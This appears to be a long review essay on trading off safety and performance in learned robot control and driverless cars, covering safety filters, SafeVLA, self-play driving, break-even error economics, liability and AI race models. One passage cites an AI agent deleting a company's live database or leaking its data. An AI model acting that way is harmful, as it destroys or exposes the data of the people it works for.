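The unconstrained learner beat AutoSafe only on the pole task, and the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. On the quadrotor task it learned almost nothing. These results are consistent with the inequality, because the policies the unconstrained learner found were far from the best available to it.

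The comparison with the unconstrained learner isn't quite fair, however, because AutoSafe and the switching filter both contain a safe controller that engineers designed from a model of the machine. That built-in knowledge, which the unconstrained learner lacks, accounts for some of the gain. AutoSafe's blending also matters, since the switching filter started with similar knowledge and did far worse on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, though, the difference between the two filters is well within the variation between runs.

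### Planning for safety and performance together

A safety filter corrects a controller that may have planned its route without accounting for safety limits. A robot may therefore head for a gap that is too narrow, stop at the last moment and have to turn back. Joint optimisation avoids this by including the safety limits when planning the whole route.

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, give the system a cost budget z. For each state x they define

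V(x, z) = the minimum, over all plans, of max{cost − z, worst danger on the way},

where danger is positive inside the forbidden region. If V is zero or less, some plan stays within budget and never enters that region. The smallest budget that passes this test is the lowest cost at which the task can be done safely.

A neural network learns V from an equation that the true V must satisfy. The team then runs the controller from 300,000 sampled states and tightens the cut-off where the network's estimates were too optimistic. In operation, the system searches for the smallest budget that passes the cut-off and takes the matching action.

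In three simulated tasks, the joint controller was safe in every test run. The table compares it with two alternatives, both using a planner that samples many possible paths. One added a safety filter, and the other added penalties for danger. The added cost is relative to the joint controller, over safe runs only.

| Task | Planner with a safety filter | Planner with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a boat past two boulders | 100% safe, 51% costlier | 89% safe, 33% costlier |
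| Follow a moving vehicle among obstacles | 100% safe, 42% costlier | 72% safe, 18% costlier |
| Guide five robots past one another | 100% safe, 192% costlier | 90% safe, 148% costlier |

A constrained learner of the kind described in the previous section was safe in only 76% of boat runs and 66% of pursuit runs. The filtered planner lost performance because of how its designers had combined safety with the task. The same safety rate was achievable on these tasks with a much smaller loss.

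Tayal and colleagues knew the equations of motion, which developers of street robots rarely do. Their guarantee is also statistical. For the boat, it is nearly certain that at least 99.9% of the states the system accepts as safe are safe. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take roughly 23 billion samples without a failure, and the result would still depend on the simulator's accuracy.

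Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, tested joint optimisation on a real seven-joint robot arm carrying a heavy load around an obstacle. The arm planned 0.6 seconds ahead, and each plan had to end in a state that a learned safety function rated as safe. The arm avoided the obstacle in eight of ten trials, compared with three for an ordinary planner and four for the same planner with a safety filter. The obstacle existed only in software. With so few trials, the improvement over the safety filter could be due to chance.

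Their simulations are less favourable to joint optimisation but support the broader view about capability. The joint method and the filter were about equally safe at most settings. With no extra safety component, the ordinary planner avoided collisions in 53% of runs when it looked six steps ahead and 84% when it looked 15 steps ahead. Its average distance from the goal rose from 0.35 m to 0.44 m, so the extra safety may have reduced performance. But the average excludes runs with collisions, so some of the increase may come from harder runs that the planner completed only when it looked further ahead.

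In theory, the joint method keeps the arm safe indefinitely, but the team concedes that in practice it has no formal guarantee, because the safety function is a neural network and can be wrong. The planner also can't always satisfy the constraint in the time available. Of 83 failures in simulation, 72 began when the planner failed to find a plan that met the safety condition, even though the arm was still in a state rated as safe. Requiring a larger safety buffer could make this worse, because a stricter condition is harder to satisfy.

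A serious objection to the optimistic view is that as robots become more complex, engineers rely more on learned approximations of safety and lose the proofs that made safety filters attractive for simple machines.

### Safety training for robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one to avoid five kinds of hazard in simulated homes, including fragile objects near the target, dangerous equipment such as stoves, and obstacles the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see.

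Each violation added one unit of safety cost. The team capped the average cost at 20% of that of an earlier model, FLaRe, and used the multiplier method from the previous section to balance the task against the cap. The table gives the task success rate followed by the safety cost per attempt.

| Task | FLaRe (trained on the task alone) | FLaRe with a fixed safety penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
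| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, safety cost fell by 83.58% and success rose by about three percentage points. The fixed penalty also made the robot safer on the two tasks that involved searching, but it lowered success by 7 to 16 points. Someone who had tried only the penalty would have concluded that a safer robot has to succeed less often.

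Both measures could improve partly because unsafe behaviour often interfered with the task. FLaRe's failed attempts tended to have higher safety costs than its successful ones. For example, a robot that keeps bumping into a corner can damage the furniture and never find the bed. The training scenes also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues removed the hazards and used simple one-room scenes, the safety cost of finding an object rose to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%.

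The robot is still far from safe, with about eight violations per fetching attempt. The trade-off also began to reappear under stricter limits, since lowering the cap from 20% to 10% may have reduced success slightly. The team demonstrated a single pick-up task on a physical robot and described the robot's obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation.

Later work has challenged SafeVLA's method and improved on its results. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training treats safety as a soft objective, so nothing stops the robot from taking a forbidden action, and proposes adding an explicit constraint layer while the robot runs. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, kept safety in the training but had the model pursue reward only where a learned function predicted it could stay safe, and focus on recovery elsewhere. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA's safety cost was 57% lower than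 SafeVLA's on average and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher, so SafeVLA had been well short of the best achievable trade-off between safety and performance.

### Driving learned in simulation

In the largest experiment on this side of the argument, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from their encounters with one another. Each copy earned reward for reaching its destination and lost it for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. Training covered 1.6 billion km and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

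In one test of how safety and performance changed with training, an obstruction closed several lanes of a highway, and all the cars had to merge to get past. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. Like the freezing robot, they had learned to avoid crashes but not yet to negotiate. After 100 billion, every car got through without an incident. More training had removed the conflict between safety and performance without any change to the rules of the road.

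The finished policy beat specialised systems on three public benchmarks. On one of them, which used recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The team judged that the policy could have avoided only five of these. In most of the other collisions, a simulated car drove into it or the scenario began with vehicles already overlapping.

In a longer simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. The surrounding traffic consisted of copies of the same policy, all set to prioritise safety, so the figure can't be compared with human crash rates. The simulator also gave the policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, whereas a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that they can't make claims about the physical world until somebody transfers such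 a policy to a vehicle.

Later studies have tested or narrowed these limits:

- *SPACeR* (2025) identifies a further obstacle, which is that policies trained against copies of themselves may develop habits that human drivers don't expect. Its training method rewards behaviour that a model of human driving finds likely.
- *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a policy from simulated camera views instead of lists of positions.
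- *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all road users the same kind of motion. *SHRED* (2026) trained vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with separate models of how each moves.
- *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open software, with a view to eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

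The gain in simulation is large, and the highway test is hard to explain if greater safety always reduces performance. It is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to real streets.

### Choosing a point on a better frontier

Even with better technology, someone still has to choose how to balance safety and performance. The Apple policy makes this choice unusually visible because its users can adjust the weight of each part of the reward without retraining the policy. Lowering the weight on red lights makes it more likely to run them when that helps it reach its goal.

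Benchmarks also differ in how they weigh safety against other goals. One in the Apple study penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Another ignores red lights, strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

The detector shows how much depends on this decision. Suppose a developer has raised the separation from 3 to 5 and now has to set the threshold:

| Detector and setting | Misses per 100,000 hazards | False alarms |
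|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 100 | 54% |
| New detector, same miss rate | 100 | 2.8% |
| New detector, set for fewer misses | 1 | 23% |
| New detector, set for very few false alarms | 2,800 | 0.1% |

The second and third settings improve on the old detector without making anything worse. The last setting would give passengers the smoothest ride but would miss 28 times as many hazards as the old detector.

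## The view that value lies in never doing the wrong thing

A developer with a better detector still has to decide how many hazards the detector may miss. One economic argument holds that customer demand already settles this for autonomous products. On this view, safety is most of what the developer sells, because customers pay for a product that nobody has to watch, and such a product is valuable only if it almost never makes a serious mistake.

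Vincent Vanhoucke, a senior engineer at Waymo, gave a version of this view in Wing's *Waymo’s Vincent Vanhoucke on Embedding AI into Physical Systems* (2025), an interview for an investment firm. He distinguished products that are valuable because of how they usually behave from those whose problems come from exceptions. A coding assistant that improves from 80% right to 90% is clearly better, because a programmer checks its work. If the same model sends code straight into a running service, its average accuracy matters much less than what happens when the code is wrong. Vanhoucke argued that many developers are improving the wrong quantity, though he did not claim that such a system has to be perfect.

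### The break-even error rate

Suppose a right action earns b, a wrong one loses L, and a share e of all actions are wrong. The average value of an action is

(1 − e)b − eL,

which is positive only if

e < b / (b + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. For a $10 taxi trip and a crash that costs $10 million, it is about one in a million. For a $1 answer from a chatbot whose mistakes cost 10 cents each, it is 91%, so the chatbot could be wrong nine times out of ten and still create value.

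Running costs make the test stricter. If energy, cleaning and wear cost $9 a trip, only $1 is left to cover crashes, and the break-even rate falls to about one crash in ten million trips.

Human drivers already do better than one in a million if fatal crashes are the only ones that cost $10 million. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 36,297 fatal crashes on American roads in 2024 over 3,294 billion miles. That is one for every 91 million miles, or one for every 18 million five-mile trips, a rate 18 times lower than one in a million. The formula therefore gives no reason for a robotaxi to be much safer than a person unless L includes more than the damage from the crash.

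A product can make many errors and still be worth using if each error costs little. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) works through a business case for automating office tasks. It assumes that 3% of the automated actions go wrong and that each error costs twice as much as the labour the action would have saved. Errors then cancel about 6% of the savings, and the project still saves money. Supervision can reduce the savings more. Together, errors and supervision absorb between 11.5% and 59% of the gross savings, depending on the scenario. These figures are assumed, not measured, but they show that such a product can be worthwhile with an error rate far above one in a million.

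### Mistakes that can and can't be undone

Someone who asks an image generator for ten pictures can keep the best and delete the rest, but a passenger who takes ten robotaxi trips needs all ten to end without a crash. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt is right | At least one of ten is right | All ten are right |
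|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99% |

How much variation a developer wants also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the quality of outputs follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst is 1.54 below it. More variation therefore helps the user of an image generator, who can keep the best picture, even if the average picture gets no better, but in a self-driving car it makes the worst trip worse.

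Discarding bad outputs works only if somebody can recognise them easily and in time. In the Axios interview about shortcuts to self-driving, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that physical AI has no "reboot or reload or refresh". Software can have the same problem. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the examples of an AI agent that deletes a company's live database or leaks its data. The benefits of automation build up over many small successes, while the failures are abrupt and hard to reverse, so buyers look at the worst case and reject systems that are "only safe in the common case". The paper's remedy is partly to change the agent's surroundings so that a failure can do only limited damage, for example by keeping a good backup from which a deleted database can be restored.

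A car's surroundings are harder to change, but its software can discard plans before the car acts on them. A planner may generate ten paths, and a safety filter may reject nine. The developer benefits from the best of many attempts until the car moves, after which every action counts.

### The O-ring model and the march of nines

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products that a single mistake can ruin. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind of seal, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, expected output is proportional to

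q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the share of the product's full value that survives one task, on average. With 100 tasks at 99%, only 37% of the value survives. At 99.9%, about 90% does.

Quantity can't replace quality in this model, so a restaurant can't replace a good chef with two mediocre ones. Improving one task is worth more when the others are done well, because its q multiplies all the rest. Better braking therefore adds much more to a car that nearly always sees pedestrians than to one that often fails to see them.

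The worst outcome in Kremer's model is a worthless product, whereas a car crash destroys far more than the value of the trip. Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers can spot a defect and stop before wasting more effort on it. The example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The most skilled people work on the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most value.

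Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, called the engineering side of the problem a "march of nines" in an October 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration can therefore be misleading. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and a decade later he thought the job was still far from done.

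The break-even formula shows what each nine is worth:

| Error rate | Nines | Average value of a $1 answer | Average value of a $10 trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | $0.89 | −$999,991 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | $1.00 | −$9,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | $1.00 | −$90 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 1 in 100 million | 8 | $1.00 | $9.90 |

The chatbot's developer gets most of the available value from the first nine. The taxi developer gains nothing from the work on the first six nines, then $9 a trip from the seventh. The eighth adds 90 cents a trip and the ninth would add 9 cents, although by Karpathy's rule each takes as much work as the seventh. At 100 million trips a year, the eighth would be worth $90 million a year and the ninth $9 million. On this argument, a developer has a strong reason to get well past break-even, but not to keep improving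 safety forever.

Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression. He wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three during his five years there.

### What removing the supervisor is worth

A car whose software has only three or four nines of reliability can still be a good product if a human supervises it. A driver who takes the wheel in time in effect discards a bad output. If the software would cause a crash once in 10,000 trips and the driver catches 999 of every 1,000 such errors, the two together crash once in ten million trips. The software can be a thousand times less reliable than a driverless system with the same crash rate. Its developer can charge for making ordinary miles less tiring while the customer handles the rare cases.

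Tesla sold such a system in 2020 and warned in the release notes that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" (Mind Matters, 2020). Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Scale AI that relying on a human in the rare cases "simplifies things tremendously" and that off-the-shelf technology already gets a developer most of the way there.

However, people pay less attention when supervising a machine that rarely fails. Suppose the software errs once in 100 trips and an alert driver misses one error in 10,000, so there is one crash per million trips. If the software becomes a hundred times more reliable, erring once in 10,000 trips, but the driver gets bored and misses one error in 100, the crash rate stays the same.

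A self-driving taxi saves the supervisor's wage only once it is reliable enough to run without a supervisor. Software that can handle 99% of a trip saves none of the wage, because nobody knows in advance when the other 1% will come, so somebody has to sit in the car throughout. In a call centre, each automated call saves some labour, because callers can wait for a person if the software can't help them. Karpathy expected AI to take about 80% of the calls there and pass the rest to people.

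*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar result by applying Kremer's multiplication to automation. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may do best to automate several at once or none. Patel suggested that, as a result, the worker who does the last 1% of a job becomes very valuable until a machine can do that too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 taxis have drivers who each cost $30 an hour, for a total wage bill of $30,000 an hour. If the cars instead drive themselves, can each reach a safe stop without help, and need one minute of remote help every two hours, the requests add up to 500 minutes of work an hour, or full-time work for about eight people. A team of 12 at the same wage costs $360 an hour, or 36 cents per car. Most of the saving comes from the cars' ability to stop safely and wait, which lets one person serve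 many of them.

Karpathy thought that driverless services still involved more people than passengers realise, and that developers had mostly moved those people out of sight rather than removed them. But he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

### Saved damages and permission to operate

Safety can earn a developer money by reducing the damage from crashes and by making it possible to operate without a driver. Comparing the cost of crashes with the fare and the driver's pay shows which of these is worth more.

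Estimates of the average crash cost per mile in the United States depend on what they include. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, used an insurance figure in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, which he wrote after Uber's fatal crash in 2018. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimated costs of $559.3 billion for 2024. NHTSA still uses costs from 2019.

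| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton | Cost of crashes to insurers | 6 cents |
| NHTSA, economic cost | Financial losses to society | 10 cents |
| National Safety Council | Lost wages and productivity, medical and administrative expenses, vehicle damage, employers' costs | 17 cents |
| NHTSA, comprehensive cost | Financial losses plus lost quality of life | 41 cents |

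The three lower rows show each total divided by the miles driven in 2024, so the NHTSA figures are approximate and probably too low at today's prices.

Fares are much higher than the crash cost of 17 cents a mile. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports average prices in San Francisco of $19.69 for a Waymo ride, $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla. Tesla charged $1.99 per kilometre, or about $3.20 a mile, roughly a third of the others' rates. The crash cost is therefore about 5% of Tesla's fare per mile and 2% of its competitors'.

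Most of a conventional fare goes to the driver. According to Gridwise, which tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings, the median Uber customer paid $18.01 in the second quarter of 2026 and Uber's average fee was $5.30, which leaves about $12.70. This is a rough figure because it mixes a median with an average and some of the remainder may go on other charges. The driver's share has been shrinking, however. Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026) found that platform fees per trip rose by more than 33% in 2025, while drivers' gross pay per trip rose by 3.6%.

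If the trip is five miles long and the car drives another five miles empty, crashes at the human rate would cost $1.70, or 17 cents a mile. If half of the $12.70 pays for the car and fuel, the driver's labour costs about $6.35. Eliminating every crash would then save about a quarter as much as eliminating the driver. Including lost quality of life raises the cost of the crashes to $4.10, which is still less than the cost of the driver. A driverless service also has to pay for sensors, depots and remote staff, so it would not keep the full $6.35 as profit. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical.

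On these figures, a developer gains more from safety by getting permission to operate than by avoiding damages, but it gets that larger benefit only once. After it has permission and has cut crash costs to a fifth of the human level, halving them again would save less than two cents a mile. If it were certain of keeping its permission, it would have little financial reason to make its system safer.

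In practice, a single crash can end that permission. Templeton notes that Uber had to halt all its self-driving operations after its fatal crash. If a $10 million crash also shut down a service that would have earned $200 million, L would be $210 million and the break-even rate would be one crash in 21 million trips, slightly stricter than the human rate of one fatal crash in 18 million. The threat of a shutdown can therefore explain a demand for better-than-human safety when damages alone do not.

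### A parked car never errs

A car that stays in the depot has a perfect safety record but earns nothing. Dolgov also said that a developer that puts too much weight on rare cases without a good way to handle them ends up with a vehicle that "never leaves the parking lot".

The break-even formula gives the value of one action, but total value also depends on how many actions the system takes. Suppose one robotaxi completes 20 trips a day and has a $10 million crash every five million trips, while a more cautious one completes 10 trips a day and has such a crash every 50 million. At $10 a trip, the first is worth $160 a day after crash costs and the second $98. Both are far better than break-even, so the number of trips matters more than the remaining difference in safety.

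In *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars* (Axios, 2018), Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, responded to Toyota's aim of building vehicles "incapable of causing an accident". He argued that excessive caution isn't even safe, because a car that is never at fault can still make crashes more likely for everyone else. If a traffic light turns red while a fast car is close behind, braking hard may be the wrong choice. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing but waits for the car to pass, a car that also stops and waits confuses everyone.

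Olson observed that many self-driving vehicles were hit from behind and frustrated other road users even at very low speeds, where their sensors were already good enough. He concluded that the main limitation was decision-making. If he is right, better judgement would make the cars both quicker and safer, which fits the view that more capable systems have less of a trade-off between speed and safety.

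Olson gave no crash data, and the record since then is mixed. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, though its cars still do better than people there. Crash counts also leave out part of the harm Olson described, because a driver may swerve around a stopped robotaxi and hit a cyclist without the robotaxi touching anyone.

The economic argument can answer this objection by counting hazards to others as part of L. It then becomes much less simple, because every action, even stopping, waiting or driving slowly, has some chance of being wrong.

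Templeton applied the case against caution to the whole industry. He estimated that delaying safe driverless cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths in the United States, because people would keep driving in the meantime. A car with one death per million miles, about 80 times worse than a human driver, would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If that experience led to a car with one death per 500 million miles, using it to replace a trillion miles of human driving would cut deaths from 12,500 to 2,000.

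The calculation assumes that dangerous early driving makes the safer car arrive sooner. Templeton conceded that public anger after a crash could delay it instead, and that the early deaths would achieve nothing if the technology never became safer than human drivers. He also pointed out that Waymo had by then driven ten million miles and caused only one minor crash, partly because it had enough money to supervise its test cars properly. Waymo's record since then makes it look even less likely that reckless testing is needed. A developer also earns nothing from the lives it saves by releasing a safer car a year earlier, so the argument is more relevant to public policy than to a company's accounts.

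### Fallback and its price

A car doesn't have to choose between driving on and staying parked. It can also ask a remote human or stop, and each of these has a price. Suppose help costs f and always leads to a completed trip, and that p is the chance that the car's own next action is wrong. Acting alone is worth b − p(b + L), and asking is worth b − f. The car should act alone only if

p < f / (b + L).

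With help at $1, a $10 fare and a $10 million crash, the limit is one in ten million. If no help is available, the car has to abandon the trip. Suppose that costs s = $40 for recovery and blocked traffic, on top of the lost fare. The car should then drive on if p is below (b + s) / (b + L), which is about one in 200,000. Without remote help, it would accept about 50 times as much risk, because abandoning the trip costs more than calling for help.

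*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks a related question about software agents, which is how many of their actions should go ahead without human review. If reviewing an action costs c and an unreviewed one does expected harm h, the best share is

(c − h) / (2βh),

where β measures how quickly errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In the paper's low-stakes example, where h is a third of c, 78% of actions should go unreviewed. When h is 80% of c, the share is 8%, and when h exceeds c it is zero. The exact numbers depend on assumptions that a reader can change. For a car, reviewing every action is impossible, so the software has to recognise which decisions need help.

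A system's ability to recognise risky tasks can deteriorate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system that gives each task a risk score and either handles it or passes it to a person. When conditions change, the same score may correspond to a higher risk, and in the model this does the most damage on tasks that were already risky. Conditions can also change for many machines at once, just when they all need help from the same people.

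In the earlier example, 12 remote workers could serve 1,000 cars that each needed a minute of help every two hours. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and each car asked for help ten times in an hour, answering them would take about 167 workers. With too few staff, cars would block junctions while they waited, so a fallback that is safe for one car can be hazardous for a fleet. A developer can pay for spare staff who are idle on most days, or teach the cars to handle dark traffic lights.

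Even expensive oversight can save money when failures are costly. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. In its illustrative example, human oversight costs $100,000 a month and cuts expected losses from $1,275,000 to $225,000, mostly by catching failures before they do damage. A developer can therefore profit from safety without making its model more accurate.

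### When the argument holds

The argument holds only when errors are costly and irreversible and the developer pays for them. A chatbot that gives $1 answers doesn't make costly errors, and its developer does well if it is right most of the time. A coding assistant may make costly errors, but a programmer can discard them before they take effect. A driverless car's errors are clearly both costly and irreversible.

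The developer may not bear the full cost of a crash, because its share depends on law and insurance. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* estimates that people not directly involved in crashes bear roughly three-quarters of the cost, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and congestion. If a developer paid only a quarter of the cost of a $10 million crash, its break-even rate would rise from one in a million to one in 250,000. It could then profit from a car that crashed up to four times as often, though each crash would be as harmful and irreversible as before.

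## Whether competition and liability reward safety, in economic theory

Some economists argue that competition makes developers less careful, because a developer that takes time over safety may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. Others expect developers to be careful because they want to avoid lawsuits, protect their reputations and keep their customers. Both sides rely on simplified mathematical models, whose conclusions depend heavily on who gets hurt, how much the developer could pay in damages and what buyers can observe.

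### Victims who aren't customers and firms that can't pay

A cost that falls on people outside a transaction is an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the purchase, as well as the car's owner.

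Suppose, with invented figures, that an improvement to a robotaxi's software costs 3 cents a mile and prevents 5 cents of expected harm, 1 cent of it to passengers and 4 cents to other road users. The improvement is worth making, but passengers will pay only 1 cent for it. A developer interested only in profit will make it only if the law holds it liable for at least half of the harm to other road users.

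A court also can't collect more than a developer has. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. It would not spend $500,000 a year to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer could judge the risk and charge for it, although Askell and colleagues warn that some harms may be too large for insurers to cover.

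Lack of money can also make a firm short-sighted. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that a company's survival inevitably comes before its internal safety goals. He adds that the penalty for cutting corners, such as a recall, may not come until after the next funding round.

### What a clean record can show

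Passengers do have a reason to pay for their own safety, but they need to know which car is safer. Deaths are so rare that passengers may not be able to judge this from a car's record. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety.

If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, its clean record must be one that a car with the human death rate would achieve at most 5% of the time. This gives

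n = ln(0.05) / ln(R).

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, at the same confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

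Waymo's 271.3 million miles by June 2026 would almost be enough if they included no deaths. Smaller developers have far less evidence. The table shows how often cars of different quality would have a clean record:

| True death rate | No deaths in 10 million miles | No deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human rate | 95% | 22% |
| Human rate | 90% | 5% |
| Twice the human rate | 80% | 0.2% |
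| Ten times the human rate | 34% | almost never |

A developer whose car is twice as deadly as a human driver will probably still have no deaths on its record after 10 million miles, and it can advertise that record just as a safer rival can. The longer test excludes the dangerous cars, but a car twice as safe as a human driver would also fail it 78% of the time.

Injuries are easier to study than deaths. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an autonomous car matches them. Buyers can therefore learn fairly quickly whether a car has many ordinary crashes. They learn much less about a fault that rarely causes a crash but usually kills someone when it does. A major software update also makes the old record less informative, because earlier software drove those miles.

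### The race to launch

Askell and colleagues, then at the AI developer OpenAI, argue that competition can weaken whatever incentives remain. When several companies are developing similar systems and the first to launch will earn the most, one company can improve its chance of being first by cutting its testing. This reduces the others' chances, so they may cut their testing too. The companies could then end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. All of them would have preferred an agreement to keep testing, but each would gain by breaking it.

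Customers benefit from price competition but not from a race that makes products more dangerous. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also want to launch early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

Race models formalise this argument. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing.

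A simpler version is easy to solve. Suppose each of N developers chooses a performance level p, and a product with that performance causes a disaster with probability cp. The number c measures how dangerous the technology is. If each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, its expected payoff as a fraction of the prize is

(p / total performance) × (1 − cp).

When each of N developers makes its best choice given what the others do, the risk of disaster is (N − 1) / (2N − 1). That is 33% with two developers, 40% with three and nearly 50% with many. A developer without rivals would take almost no risk, because in this model it wins the same prize however slow its product is.

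The result depends on a large reward for winning. Askell and colleagues concede that AI developers may not have a first-mover advantage. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer rules. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, developers have little reason to take risks to win.

### Spending a safety advance on performance

The formula for the risk of disaster does not include c, the danger of the technology. If researchers find a way to halve c, each developer doubles its performance by making a faster or more capable product, so the risk stays the same.

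Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes this effect in a more detailed model by Robert Trager and colleagues. The effect is called risk compensation, which means taking more risk when an activity becomes safer. Risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, but competition can remove all of the benefit of a safety advance. In some versions of the model, a safety advance increases total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

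Safety advances do reduce risk once developers can't easily improve performance. Suppose there are two developers, c is 1/3 and each chooses a performance of 1, so the risk is 33%. Halving c would lead them to choose a performance of 2, but if the technology allows no more than 1.2, the risk falls to 20%. Speed limits have a similar effect on robotaxis, because a developer can't legally use better perception to exceed them, though it can still use better perception to operate in heavier rain or on harder roads.

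If a developer is liable for damages of m times the prize when its product causes a disaster, the risk in this simple model is divided by 1 + m. With two developers, damages equal to the prize cut the risk from 33% to 17%, and damages of nine times the prize cut it to 3%. This agrees with the explanation that Askell and colleagues give for the drug industry. But liability reduces the risk only if the developer can pay, and a start-up probably can't pay nine times the value of the market it hopes to win.

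### When one crash hurts every developer

A developer may also lose money when a rival's car crashes, because the public may turn against all driverless cars. Models of companies racing to build advanced AI include a much stronger form of this shared risk, in which one disaster ruins everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

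*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even the prospect of an enormous loss doesn't deter firms from launching. In its model, the loss enters every firm's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a firm compares waiting with launching. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because the leading firm in their model can reduce the danger by pausing. Whether a shared risk encourages restraint therefore depends on how much one firm's restraint reduces that risk.

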